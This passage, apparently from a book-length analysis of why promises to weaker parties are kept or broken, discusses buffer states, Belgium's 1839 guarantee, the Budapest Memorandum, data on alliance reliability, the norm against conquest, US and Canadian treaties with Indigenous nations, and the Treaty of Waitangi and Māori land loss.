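Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die. Each rival has a reason to keep the other out, but neither can make a believable promise not to take the buffer state, so each fears that the other will move first. This is another example of the commitment problem.

Suppose two rivals could split a buffer state's land evenly, and each half is worth 50. They will leave the buffer alone only if, for each of them, the forts, garrisons and risk of war that come with a shared border would outweigh that gain. Each must also trust the other not to seize the land first.

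Rivalry between Britain and France protected the independence of Siam, now Thailand, but not its borders. In January 1896 the two powers promised each other not to send troops into the river basin at the centre of the country. Siam was not a party to the agreement and had little say over territory outside the basin. It had already given up Laos to France in 1893, and it ceded more land to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909.

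Small states can lose the protection they get from rivalry between stronger powers if the rivals cooperate or one defeats the other. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it ceased to exist as an independent state for over a century. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, bitter enemies until then, secretly agreed to divide it again. European rivalry gave Native nations in North America bargaining power only while it lasted. Most of Germany's small states vanished between 1803 and 1806, when Austria could no longer balance France, though many of their princes kept private estates.

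However, Lemke (2025), in *Political Geography and the Survival of States*, considers whether territorial disputes both turn countries into buffers and cause their deaths. If so, a country between two rivals but without such disputes would be in less danger than Fazal's finding suggests.

### Belgium and Luxembourg

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In a treaty of 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed its independence and permanent neutrality. Britain in particular didn't want a great power holding the coast opposite its own. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded, and neither did.

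In August 1914 Germany's plan for beating France quickly required its army to march through Belgium. The German chancellor admitted in parliament that this broke international law and promised to make amends once Germany reached its military goals. He also complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper". Britain declared war on 4 August.

The treaty alone doesn't explain why Britain fought. On 29 July the cabinet had concluded that defending Belgium would be a matter of policy more than of legal obligation, and on 2 August it promised France naval protection in the Channel, before German troops had entered Belgium. German troops occupied Luxembourg that same day, although the powers had guaranteed its neutrality in 1867. Britain took no action, arguing that the guarantee was collective and that no single power had to enforce it alone. Britain also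 had less strategic interest in Luxembourg, which, unlike Belgium, had no coast.

Still, the promise to Belgium probably influenced the British cabinet. The cabinet was deeply divided over helping France, and the invasion of Belgium gave most ministers a reason for war they could agree on, so only two resigned. Belgium was still occupied for four years, but the guarantee helped bring Britain into the war, and the Allied victory restored the country.

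### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited what Polskie Radio (2025) calls the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so experts still disagree about how much the weapons were worth to Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and on 5 December 1994 it joined Russia, Britain and the United States in signing the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

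The three powers promised to "respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They reaffirmed their obligation not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows, and promised not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, with one exception for attacks by a nuclear power's allies. If Ukraine suffered aggression, or a threat of it, "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek immediate action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They agreed to consult if any question arose about these commitments. The text did not require Britain or the United States to send soldiers or weapons.

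The English title has "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that normally mean "guarantees". All three versions are equally valid. The choice of word probably mattered little, because the text sets out the same limited duties in all three languages.

In 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea. President Putin suggested that the recent overthrow of Ukraine's government had created a new state, and that Russia had signed nothing with it. British officials had used much the same argument against the nawab of Bengal in 1870. The United States and Britain met Ukraine for consultations, but Russia stayed away. That October Ukraine registered the Budapest Memorandum with the United Nations, nearly twenty years after signing it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* concluded that the seizure had proved the document useless.

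That judgement is too simple, because the memorandum never obliged anyone to stop Russia. Fazal thinks the West's weak response in 2014 probably encouraged Putin. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, although the 1994 text required neither. In both 1914 and 2022, outside powers seem to have acted more on their interest in the outcome than on what they had signed.

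Ukraine, like the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, had fulfilled its side of the bargain at the start. By 2014 Russia had what it wanted from the agreement, and Ukraine could not take the warheads back.

### How often allies keep their word

Many states seek a firmer promise by signing a defence alliance, in which each member agrees to help any other member that is attacked. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Studies from the 1980s had put the figure at only about 25 per cent, largely because they counted an ally as unreliable whenever it stayed out of a war, even if the treaty promised only neutrality or didn't cover that war.

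*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reviews this research, including a 2018 study by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann that extended the count to 2003. A state honours its promise if it fights beside its ally, or stays neutral if neutrality was all it promised. It violates the promise if it stays out when it should have fought, or fights on the other side. The 2018 study counts a state as fighting if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 of them. The table's case counts and its split at 1945 for defence alliances are calculated from Storm's figures.

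| Period | Agreements | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 (Leeds and colleagues) | Defence, offence and non-aggression | 74.5% |
| 1816–2003 (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann) | All types | 50% |
| 1816–2003 (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann) | Defence only | 41% (42 of 102) |
| 1816–1944 (same study) | Defence only | 61% (36 of 59) |
| 1945–2003 (same study) | Defence only | 14% (6 of 43) |

Part of the drop after 1945 comes from the method. An alliance enters the data only when a war between states tests it, so one that deters every attacker never counts as a success. Wars tested 53 per cent of the alliances active before 1945 and only 19 per cent of those active afterwards. In the data, the United States honoured none of its commitments. Two of its five failures come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, because it had promised to defend both. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of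 1958, even though American warships escorted supplies to the islands China was shelling and Taiwan kept the islands.

In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) counted again with updated data and estimate that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with several members, though a few closely related cases account for the low figure in those alliances. Two thirds is probably the best single estimate for alliances invoked in war, and the figure for all alliances is likely higher.

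Johnson and Wolford, in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, cite Leeds's finding that changes in military strength, in either direction, are among the strongest predictors of a broken alliance in wartime. An ally that has grown stronger may no longer need the partnership, and one that has grown weaker may be unable to help. Alliances therefore tend to fail in the same conditions in which small states need them.

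### Why conquest became rare

Since 1945 states have seldom absorbed one another. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, attributes this to a shared rule that states should not use force to change borders. By his count, about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 per cent since. Governments wrote the rule into the League of Nations Covenant in 1919 and the UN Charter in 1945.

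But other things changed at about the same time, and each would alter the breach condition. Freer trade made territory less worth seizing, because a country could buy what it once had to conquer. Nuclear weapons made any war that might draw in a great power more dangerous. The United States became strong enough to punish conquerors, and it had no large territorial ambitions left. Fazal points out that President Woodrow Wilson could defend other countries' borders more easily because the United States had already completed its own conquests, including those of Native American land.

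The best evidence for the rule against annexation comes from countries that other states invaded but did not annex. The Soviet Union installed a friendly government in Hungary in 1956, Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, and the United States occupied Afghanistan and Iraq without claiming their land. Nuclear weapons and trade do little to explain why an army already in control of a capital would leave the border unchanged. But ruling through a client government may be cheaper than annexation, as the East India Company's use of the nawabs suggests.

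Kuwait's oil made it well worth taking despite the rule against conquest, and Iraq seized it in 1990. Kuwait recovered its independence because a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out, so the case is better evidence that American power protects small states than that the rule does. No such coalition has fought Russia, partly because Russia has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons make great powers more careful with each other, but they can also protect a great power that attacks a small neighbour.

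American power explains less about Africa, where governments agreed in 1964 to keep their colonial borders. As Kenya's UN ambassador said in 2022, "we would settle for the borders that we inherited". Nearly all of these states had peoples living on both sides of a frontier, and they protected one another because each was vulnerable to territorial claims.

Two findings complicate any explanation based on the rule. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* finds that death rates after 1945 fell more for unrecognised territories than for sovereign states, although the rule is supposed to protect recognised states above all. Seizures of land also continued, mostly on a smaller scale. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that the political scientist Daniel Altman counted 112 seizures between 1918 and 2016 in which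 a state simply took land and left its owner to decide whether to fight. Protectors may decide that a small seizure is not worth opposing.

This evidence suggests that the rule helped most where states already had their own reasons to keep it, and that elsewhere it depended heavily on American enforcement. The rule also protects governments more than their people. Fazal notes that Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to guard his borders. The Indian princes had similar security under British protection.

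### Ukraine, Greenland and the value of recognition

*Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), the opening of an essay by Fazal, warns that more wars of conquest may follow if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if other countries recognise the transfer. Recognition can decide who owns a lost state's property abroad, even when an army already holds its territory. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. The United States never recognised the annexation and kept the three countries' assets frozen and out of Soviet hands. Britain also held Baltic gold, but sold it in the late 1960s to settle claims between British citizens and the Soviet Union. It handed over an equivalent amount only after the three countries regained independence in 1991. Fazal estimates that about half the states that have ended violently since 1816 later re-emerged.

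In 2025 President Trump suggested that Ukraine should give up territory to end the war, and he talked of annexing Canada and Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. China Daily (2026) reported in January that he had repeatedly said the United States "absolutely needs Greenland" and had refused to rule out force. The paper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own territorial claims and an interest in portraying the United States as the main threat to the rule against conquest. Talk of annexation is also much less serious than an invasion. But Denmark has relied on the United States for its defence since both joined NATO in 1949, and neither an alliance nor a general rule does much to protect a small state from the power that defends it.

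## Treaties between North American governments and Indigenous nations

The Indigenous nations inside the United States have faced a more extreme version of Denmark's problem for two centuries. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall called them "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship with the United States to that of a ward with a guardian. But the United States wanted their land, and no outside power would punish it for breaking a treaty. The nations could still appeal to American courts, because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land and gives federal judges life tenure.

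### Rivals, settlers and soldiers

While Britain, France and Spain competed for North America, an Indigenous nation that disliked one power's terms could turn to another. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes treaties in this period as a pragmatic choice by governments that couldn't defeat the nations in war. In 1791 a confederacy of nations destroyed most of an American army in the Ohio country. According to Windisch (2018), that defeat convinced many politicians that the new republic needed a standing army. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought an Indian war "too serious a thing to risk" over a few settlers on Indian land.

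Britain had encouraged the confederacy but protected it poorly. In the peace talks of 1814, Britain demanded a separate Indian territory south of the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand so it could end its war with the United States. The peace treaty promised the nations the lands they had held in 1811, but the United States never returned them.

After 1815 the number of settlers mattered more than diplomacy. The non-Indigenous population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and even sparse settlement in one county made a nation more likely to cede land in the next county. An 1807 law allowed the army to remove squatters from Indian land, but the army rarely did. From 1830 Congress gave squatters the first right to buy public land they had occupied illegally.

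The nations also had only one possible buyer for their land, much like the trappers of Hudson Bay after 1821. A 1790 law voided any purchase of Indian land not made under a federal treaty. This protected the nations from swindlers, but it also gave the government a monopoly, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823).

### Raiding or trading

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why relations that began fairly peacefully became so violent. In their model, each side decides whether to press its claim to a piece of land. If both do, they either agree on a price or fight. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a price that suits them both.

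Negotiations over land can fail when other people pay for the settlers' war, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose settlers want land that a nation values at 100, and fighting for it would cost them 60. They will pay any price below 60 to avoid the fight. The nation thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the land in a war that would cost it 20, so it will sell for anything above 20, and the two sides can agree. But if the army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere cover 50 of the 60, the settlers will offer no more than 10, and the nation will fight.

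Anderson and McChesney's main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Indigenous nations than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles became more frequent and treaties stopped. The article connects the change to the standing army formed during the Mexican War of the 1840s. The American Conservative puts more weight on the army's growth after the Civil War, which created officers whose careers depended on fighting. It adds that the land of bison hunters on the Plains was harder to buy because it was less clearly defined than that of eastern farmers.

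The count has weaknesses. In 1871 Congress stopped recognising Indian nations as powers with whom the United States could make treaties, but officials negotiated 97 more agreements with them by 1904, so the end of treaties was partly a change of name. Treaties were also not always voluntary, and some of the worst seizures of the 1830s were carried out under documents called treaties.

*U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (Spirling, 2012) comes closer to measuring what the nations had to accept. Spirling used a computer to compare the language of nearly 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911. He then placed each one on a scale of harshness, using these comparisons and known examples of mild and harsh documents. If political institutions decided the terms, harshness should have jumped after 1871, when the House of Representatives joined the president and the Senate in having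 a say over agreements.

The terms of US agreements with Indigenous nations became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the nations weaker, rather than when Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. Summarizing his results in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker side when the other side's power is overwhelming.

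His method measures wording, so it can't show whether the government kept its promises. The nations signing treaties in 1860 were also mostly different from those signing in 1800. Still, terms worsened decades before battles became more frequent, which is evidence against blaming the army too much. *The elasticity of force*, a thesis at Montana State University, fits both findings because it treats military strength as a way for the government to lower the price of land without fighting.

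The price paid for Indian land was certainly low. An Independent Institute essay hostile to the federal government cites Anderson and McChesney's figure of about $800 million paid by the twentieth century. That is about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre.

Some nations signed treaties and received nothing in return. In 1851 more than a hundred nations in California agreed to give up about 66 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost all the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that once miners wanted the reserved land, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". If he was right, the federal government couldn't make a believable promise even when it meant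 to keep it, because it didn't control its own citizens.

### Worcester v. Georgia and removal

Georgia wanted the land of the Cherokee, who had farms and a written constitution. A gold rush began on their territory in about 1829. The state declared its laws in force on Cherokee land and imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living there without its permission. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country and that Worcester should go free.

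Georgia ignored the ruling. The Court had no soldiers to enforce it, and President Andrew Jackson, whose policy was to move the eastern nations west of the Mississippi, did not want to provide any. That year Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. Its governor released the missionary, Worcester, in January 1833, when Jackson needed Georgia's support in a quarrel with South Carolina, but the Cherokee gained nothing from the case.

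In December 1835 federal officials signed a treaty at New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who were willing to leave. The nation's elected government rejected it, and thousands of Cherokee signed petitions against it. The Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Historians often put the deaths at about 4,000 out of 16,000. The Intercept (2020) gives an estimate of 3,500 deaths among 15,000 Muscogee (Creek), who were removed slightly earlier.

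The treaties of Indigenous nations in Michigan were no stronger, yet most of their people stayed. By 1838 officials were urging them to go west too, but only 651 of about 8,000 did. Michigan's soil and climate attracted fewer settlers than Georgia's, so there was less to gain by forcing Indigenous people out. Some of them used savings from their treaty payments to buy back land at public sales.

English creditors were safer once they were well represented in Parliament. The Cherokee had no vote in Georgia or in Congress, and Georgia's voters stood to receive Cherokee land, so in this respect the Cherokee were more like England's Jews in 1290 than like those creditors.

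### What removal cost the United States

The United States suffered heavy losses when it tried to remove the Seminole from Florida, but these are weak evidence that breaking promises damages a stronger party's reputation. The Seminole refused to go west and fought from December 1835 to August 1842, according to the US Army's *Named Campaigns*. The war killed about 1,500 American soldiers, mostly through disease, and cost at least $30 million, whereas the Removal Act of 1830 had set aside $500,000 for moving all the eastern nations. In 1837 American troops captured the Seminole leader Osceola under a flag of truce, which probably made the rest less willing to negotiate. But the Seminole were resisting their own removal, so most of the American losses were the ordinary losses of using force (the C of the breach condition) and not a loss of reputation.

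A better test is how the removed nations behaved when another government sought their loyalty. In 1861 the Confederacy signed treaties with the Cherokee, Muscogee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole, and promised to take over the payments that Washington owed them. Resentment of removal probably contributed, but it can't be the main reason, because the states that had pushed hardest for removal were now in the Confederacy. The Union had also withdrawn its troops and withheld the nations' money, and many of the nations' leaders owned slaves. After the war the United States used these alliances to justify new treaties, including one in which the Muscogee sold the western half of their land for 30 cents an acre.

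The Santee Sioux in Minnesota had sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000 in 1851, according to the Independent Institute. In the summer of 1862 the money due to them was late and their crops had failed. They attacked the settlements, and the Union had to send troops in the middle of the Civil War. A military commission sentenced 303 men to death, and President Lincoln allowed 38 of the executions. The Institute attributes this to his fear that a larger number would give European governments an excuse to help the Confederacy. Lincoln told the Senate that he had tried to separate men who had taken part in massacres from those who had only fought in battles. Foreign opinion may have mattered to him, but that distinction is enough to explain his decision.

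Little evidence suggests that removal made other nations refuse to negotiate with the United States. They signed many more treaties between 1840 and 1871, on terms that rank among the harsher ones on Spirling's scale. They had good reason to distrust the United States, but no other government was offering to buy or protect their land.

### Congress breaks its own treaties

The law of 1871 left existing treaties in force, but Congress soon began to override them. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into plots, often of 160 acres, for individual members. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. It opened the "surplus" land to settlers. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) mentions the often-cited estimate that the nations lost 90 million acres under this policy,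 called allotment. They had held about 138 million when it began.

An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache of the southern Plains made any further sale of their reservation invalid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners claimed to have enough signatures, and the nations complained of fraud. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued to stop it, but settlers had taken up the land before the case reached the Supreme Court.

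In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Court refused to consider whether the signatures were genuine. It assumed that Congress had acted in good faith and held that Congress could break an Indian treaty, a power "not subject to be controlled by the judicial department". According to the University of Idaho's *Plateau Treaties/Executive Orders, War and Dawes Act*, the ruling remains the basis for the view that treaty rights last only as long as Congress lets them. The government could also obtain a great deal of land through treaties alone. According to the same page, the Nez Perce had 13 million acres before their 1855 treaty, 5 million after it, and 780,000 after an 1863 treaty that followed a gold discovery.

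Farrell and colleagues have tried to measure the total loss of land by compiling records of where each nation in the contiguous United States once lived and comparing them with its recognised land today.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in total area, counting shared land once for each nation | 98.9% |
| Fall in total area, counting each place once | 93.9% |
| Nations with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
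| Average size of the remaining nations' land, compared with their historical area | 2.6% |
| Average distance of forced migration | 239 km |

The study counts a nation recorded anywhere in a historical county as having lived across all of it, but uses exact boundaries for today's reservations, which exaggerates the loss of land. Gaps in the old records have the opposite effect, and according to the study, its estimate of the original area is probably too low. Neither problem is likely to change the overall result much.

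### Paying for the Black Hills

An 1868 treaty with the Lakota and their allies, whom the government called the Sioux, also required three quarters of the men to sign before they could give up land. It reserved the western half of what is now South Dakota for them, including the Black Hills. Miners found gold there in 1874, and the Sioux refused the government's offer to buy the hills. After the war of 1876, Congress cut off their food rations until they gave up the hills. Commissioners collected signatures from about a tenth of the men, and Congress took the land in 1877.

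The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. They won in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), when the Supreme Court dropped its 1903 assumption that Congress had acted in good faith toward tribes. The Court held that if Congress takes treaty land without trying to give its fair value, the Constitution requires compensation, with interest.

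The Black Hills had been worth $17.1 million in 1877, and simple interest at 5 per cent brought the award to about $105 million. With interest compounded annually, it would have been about $2.6 billion, roughly 25 times as much.

The Sioux refused the money, because taking it could have meant accepting the loss of land they regard as sacred and had never agreed to sell. The money stayed in a government account and had grown to more than a billion dollars by the 2010s. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning some of the federally owned land in the hills, but Congress never passed his bill.

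The court in effect turned a breach into a compulsory sale at a price that judges set a century later. Later governments have some reason for restraint, since they may eventually have to pay. But a politician who wants land now will probably not worry much about compensation paid after his death.

### McGirt and Castro-Huerta

When the Muscogee moved west in the 1830s, the United States promised that the new land would be theirs permanently and that no state would ever govern them. Congress later divided the land into plots, most of which passed to outsiders. Oklahoma prosecuted crimes there for over a century as though the reservation no longer existed.

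The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Oklahoma had no power to try Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole whom the state had convicted of sexually abusing a child. In the opinion, excerpted in Teaching American History's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch accepted that Congress had broken many promises to the Muscogee and that it could abolish their reservation. But he held that Congress had never done so, and that unlawful acts, however long they went on, were "never enough to amend the law". The Government of India had taken the opposite position in 1877, telling the princes that long practice could override their treaties.

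*McGirt* changed which government could prosecute crimes involving Native Americans in eastern Oklahoma, where about two million people live, most of them not Native. Nobody lost a house or farm because of the ruling, but it was still disruptive. Oklahoma estimated that it would have to hand over more than 18,000 cases a year, according to the next ruling, as published by FindLaw.

That ruling, *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), gave the state back the power to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native victims. The majority said the Court had long since abandoned the view in *Worcester* that Indian country was separate from the states. Gorsuch wrote in dissent, "Where this Court once stood firm, today it wilts," as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Like *McGirt*, the case was decided five to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Gorsuch in *McGirt*, died between the two rulings,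 and her successor, Amy Coney Barrett, voted with the new majority.

Ginsburg had written the opinion in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). New York State had bought Oneida land around 1800 without the federal approval that the law of 1790 required. The Oneida later bought some of it back and claimed that the city could not tax it. The Court ruled that they had waited too long to regain authority over an area where others had lived for two centuries. Courts seem most willing to enforce an old promise when doing so would disturb few people who have come to rely on the breach.

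The limits have since become clearer. In July 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend *McGirt* to taxes, and held that a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still owed state income tax. The month before, President Trump withdrew the federal government from a 2023 agreement to restore salmon in the Columbia River basin, made with Oregon, Washington and four tribes, including the Nez Perce. The tribes' treaty rights to fish there date from 1855 and remain in force. But the 2023 agreement was only a promise by the previous administration, so the next one could drop it without congressional approval.

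### What became of the yearly payments

Canada signed the first of eleven numbered treaties in 1871, the year the US Congress ended treaty-making with Indigenous nations. Most of the numbered treaties promised each person $5 a year, and the government still pays that amount. The annual payment to the Anishinaabe under the Robinson treaties has been $4 per person since 1875. Inflation reduces the value of fixed payments like these even when the government makes them as promised.

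Canadian consumer prices have risen about 27-fold since 1914, an average of 3 per cent a year, so $4 today buys what 15 cents bought then. The table shows what the payment would be now if it had been tied to other measures since 1875. It assumes that prices changed little between 1875 and 1914 and, in the last row, that real incomes grew by 2 per cent a year.

| What the payment follows | Yearly payment per person now |
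|---|---|
| Nothing, as happened | $4 |
| Prices | about $100 |
| Prices and average real incomes | about $2,000 |

The last row is closest to what the Anishinaabe had bargained for. The *Restoule* ruling left the amount open, and in January 2025 Canada and Ontario offered the Lake Superior communities $3.6 billion, a little over a third of the Lake Huron settlement. The communities' experts had estimated the loss at up to $126 billion, so the communities rejected the offer and went back to court. Even after a court finds a breach, the parties can remain far apart on compensation.

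Canadian judges have a stronger legal basis for protecting treaty rights than American judges do. Canada's constitution has protected these rights since 1982, and governments have to justify to a court any law that infringes them. The U.S. Congress can still cancel a treaty right if it says so clearly, though it may have to pay compensation.

The oldest payment of this kind that the United States still makes comes from the Treaty of Canandaigua, which it signed in November 1794 with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of six nations in New York. American troops were then fighting the nations of the Ohio country, and the government badly wanted the Haudenosaunee to stay neutral. It promised them goods worth $4,500 every year. Much of this still comes as cloth, but the sum has never risen, and it would take well over $100,000 today to buy what $4,500 bought then. Many Haudenosaunee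 value the cloth as proof that the treaty is still in force.

The same treaty promised the Seneca, one of the six nations, that the United States would never claim their land "nor disturb them" in its use. In the 1960s the Army Corps of Engineers built the Kinzua Dam on the Allegheny River to control floods around Pittsburgh. The dam flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land and forced about 600 people to move. The Seneca had sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1958 that Congress had overridden the treaty when it funded the dam. The government kept sending the cloth throughout, and in 1964 Congress gave the Seneca about $15 million in compensation.

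## The Treaty of Waitangi, its breach and its partial redress

The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Indigenous nations, but the British Crown relied on one in New Zealand. More than 500 chiefs of the Māori, the country's Indigenous people, signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, when Māori outnumbered settlers by about forty to one. By 1901 settlers outnumbered Māori by about seventeen to one and held most of the land. Since the 1980s the Crown has apologised to many tribes and returned a small part of what they lost, although no foreign power forced it to.

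### Two texts

William Hobson, a naval captain whom London had sent to bring New Zealand under British rule, had the treaty drafted in English. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight, and nearly all the chiefs who signed the treaty signed the Māori version. The table uses *English text* from the Waitangi Tribunal, the official body that hears claims under the treaty. *English text* prints both versions, with a modern translation of the Māori by Hugh Kawharu.

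| Article | English text | Māori text, as Kawharu translates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen "the complete government" (kāwanatanga) over their land |
| 2 | The Queen guarantees Māori their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish to keep them, and the chiefs give her the exclusive right to buy land | The Queen will protect the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" (tino rangatiratanga) over lands, villages and treasures, and the chiefs will sell her land at an agreed price |
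| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori receive protection and the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Māori had no direct equivalent of "sovereignty", because each chief had authority over his own area and nobody ruled the whole country. The translators used kāwanatanga, which comes from a Māori form of the word "governor". According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*, Māori knew the term as the position held by Pontius Pilate in the New Testament and by the governor of New South Wales. Rangatiratanga comes from rangatira, meaning chief, and described the authority chiefs already had. A chief could reasonably have thought he was letting the Queen govern the settlers while he kept control of his own people.

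In 2014 the Tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown was sovereign regardless. The historian Ned Fletcher has argued that the British officials behind the English text also expected the tribes to go on governing themselves, which would make the English and Māori texts closer in meaning than most people assume.

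The difference between the English and Māori texts matters a great deal for political power but much less for land. Both promised that Māori could keep their land if they wanted to, so taking it against their will breached both.

### From majority to minority

In the 1840s and 1850s Māori farmers grew much of the food that settlers in Auckland ate. They also ran flour mills and shipped wheat to Australia in their own vessels. *Māori land ownership in 1860*, in the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia Te Ara, says they still had a dominant role in agriculture that year. Settlers who came into conflict with Māori therefore risked food shortages as well as military defeat.

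The population figures in Te Ara show how quickly the balance changed. The shares in the last column are calculated from them.

| Year | Māori | Settlers and their descendants | Māori share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 98% |
| 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 49% |
| 1874 | 47,000 | 299,000 | 14% |
| 1881 | 46,000 | 488,000 | 9% |
| 1891 | 44,000 | 624,000 | 7% |
| 1901 | 46,000 | 770,000 | 6% |

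Immigration caused most of this change, but Māori numbers also fell by up to 30 per cent between 1840 and 1860 because of measles, influenza, tuberculosis and other new diseases.

Māori sold land fastest where few of them lived. The Crown and the New Zealand Company, a private settlement business, had bought nearly 99 per cent of the South Island by 1865, according to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*. Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe there, sold 34.5 million acres for £14,750, about a tenth of a penny an acre. Under the treaty, Ngāi Tahu could lawfully sell only to the Crown, which then failed to provide most of the reserves, schools and hospitals its agents had promised.

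Māori still held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860. In 1858 several tribes had chosen a king, largely to stop further land sales. The King movement resembled the medieval merchants' boycotts, except that its members refused to sell land rather than goods. War broke out in 1860 over a disputed purchase in Taranaki, on the west coast. In July 1863 Governor George Grey sent troops into the Waikato, the movement's heartland south of Auckland.

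British taxpayers paid for most of the soldiers, so the colonists who wanted the Waikato's farmland bore only part of the cost of fighting for it. Settlers in the American West had the same advantage. In 1863 the colonial parliament, in which Māori had no seats until 1868, passed a law allowing the government to confiscate land from any tribe "engaged in rebellion". Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land*, a government guide for landowners, says the government confiscated 1.3 million hectares (3.2 million acres) in total. Ngāti Maniapoto, among the king's most determined supporters, lost little because the army never occupied most of their hilly country. Some tribes that had stayed out of the war lost good land that the troops could reach.

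### How the Native Land Court turned ownership into sales

Māori lost more land through the courts than to the army. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori Land Court turns 159* (2024) reports that eight million acres of the North Island passed to Europeans through the Native Land Court and related laws, and that the Māori share had dropped to 40 per cent by about 1880.

Parliament created the Native Land Court in 1862 and reorganised it in 1865. Parliament also ended the Crown's exclusive right to buy, which should have raised prices by letting settlers bid against each other. But the court also changed who could sell. Under Māori custom, the group that occupied land decided together what to do with it. The court investigated who the owners were and issued them a certificate of title, which they could exchange for an ordinary freehold that they could sell. By June 1872 it had issued titles to just over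 five million acres, according to Te Ara's *Native Land Court, 1865*.

The act of 1865 allowed no more than ten names on a title. A tribe could in theory hold a block of over 5,000 acres in its own name, but Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865* says this apparently never happened. The people named on a title became its outright owners in law, even if their relatives thought of them as trustees, and could sell without asking anyone.

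Nobody had to bring land to the court, but if a few members of a group applied, the others had to attend or risk losing their rights. They paid for surveys, fees and lodgings, often on credit. Te Ara's *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865* quotes an 1883 complaint in the New Zealand Herald that owners could wait for months and spend more on securing their land than it was worth. Many then sold land to pay the debts they had run up proving ownership.

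Parliament dropped the ten-owner rule in 1873 and had the court list every owner instead. This was fairer, but buyers could now acquire a block share by share, and the tribe, unlike a merchant guild, could no longer stop its members from selling. Suppose a hundred people own land that is worth £10 to each of them if it stays whole, and a buyer offers £5 a share. They are all better off if everyone refuses. But if the buyer gets thirty shares, he can ask the court to divide the block, and the other owners will have to pay for a new survey of a broken-up piece of land. If that reduces a remaining share to £4, anyone who expects thirty others to sell should also sell, and the whole block may go for half of what it was worth to its owners.

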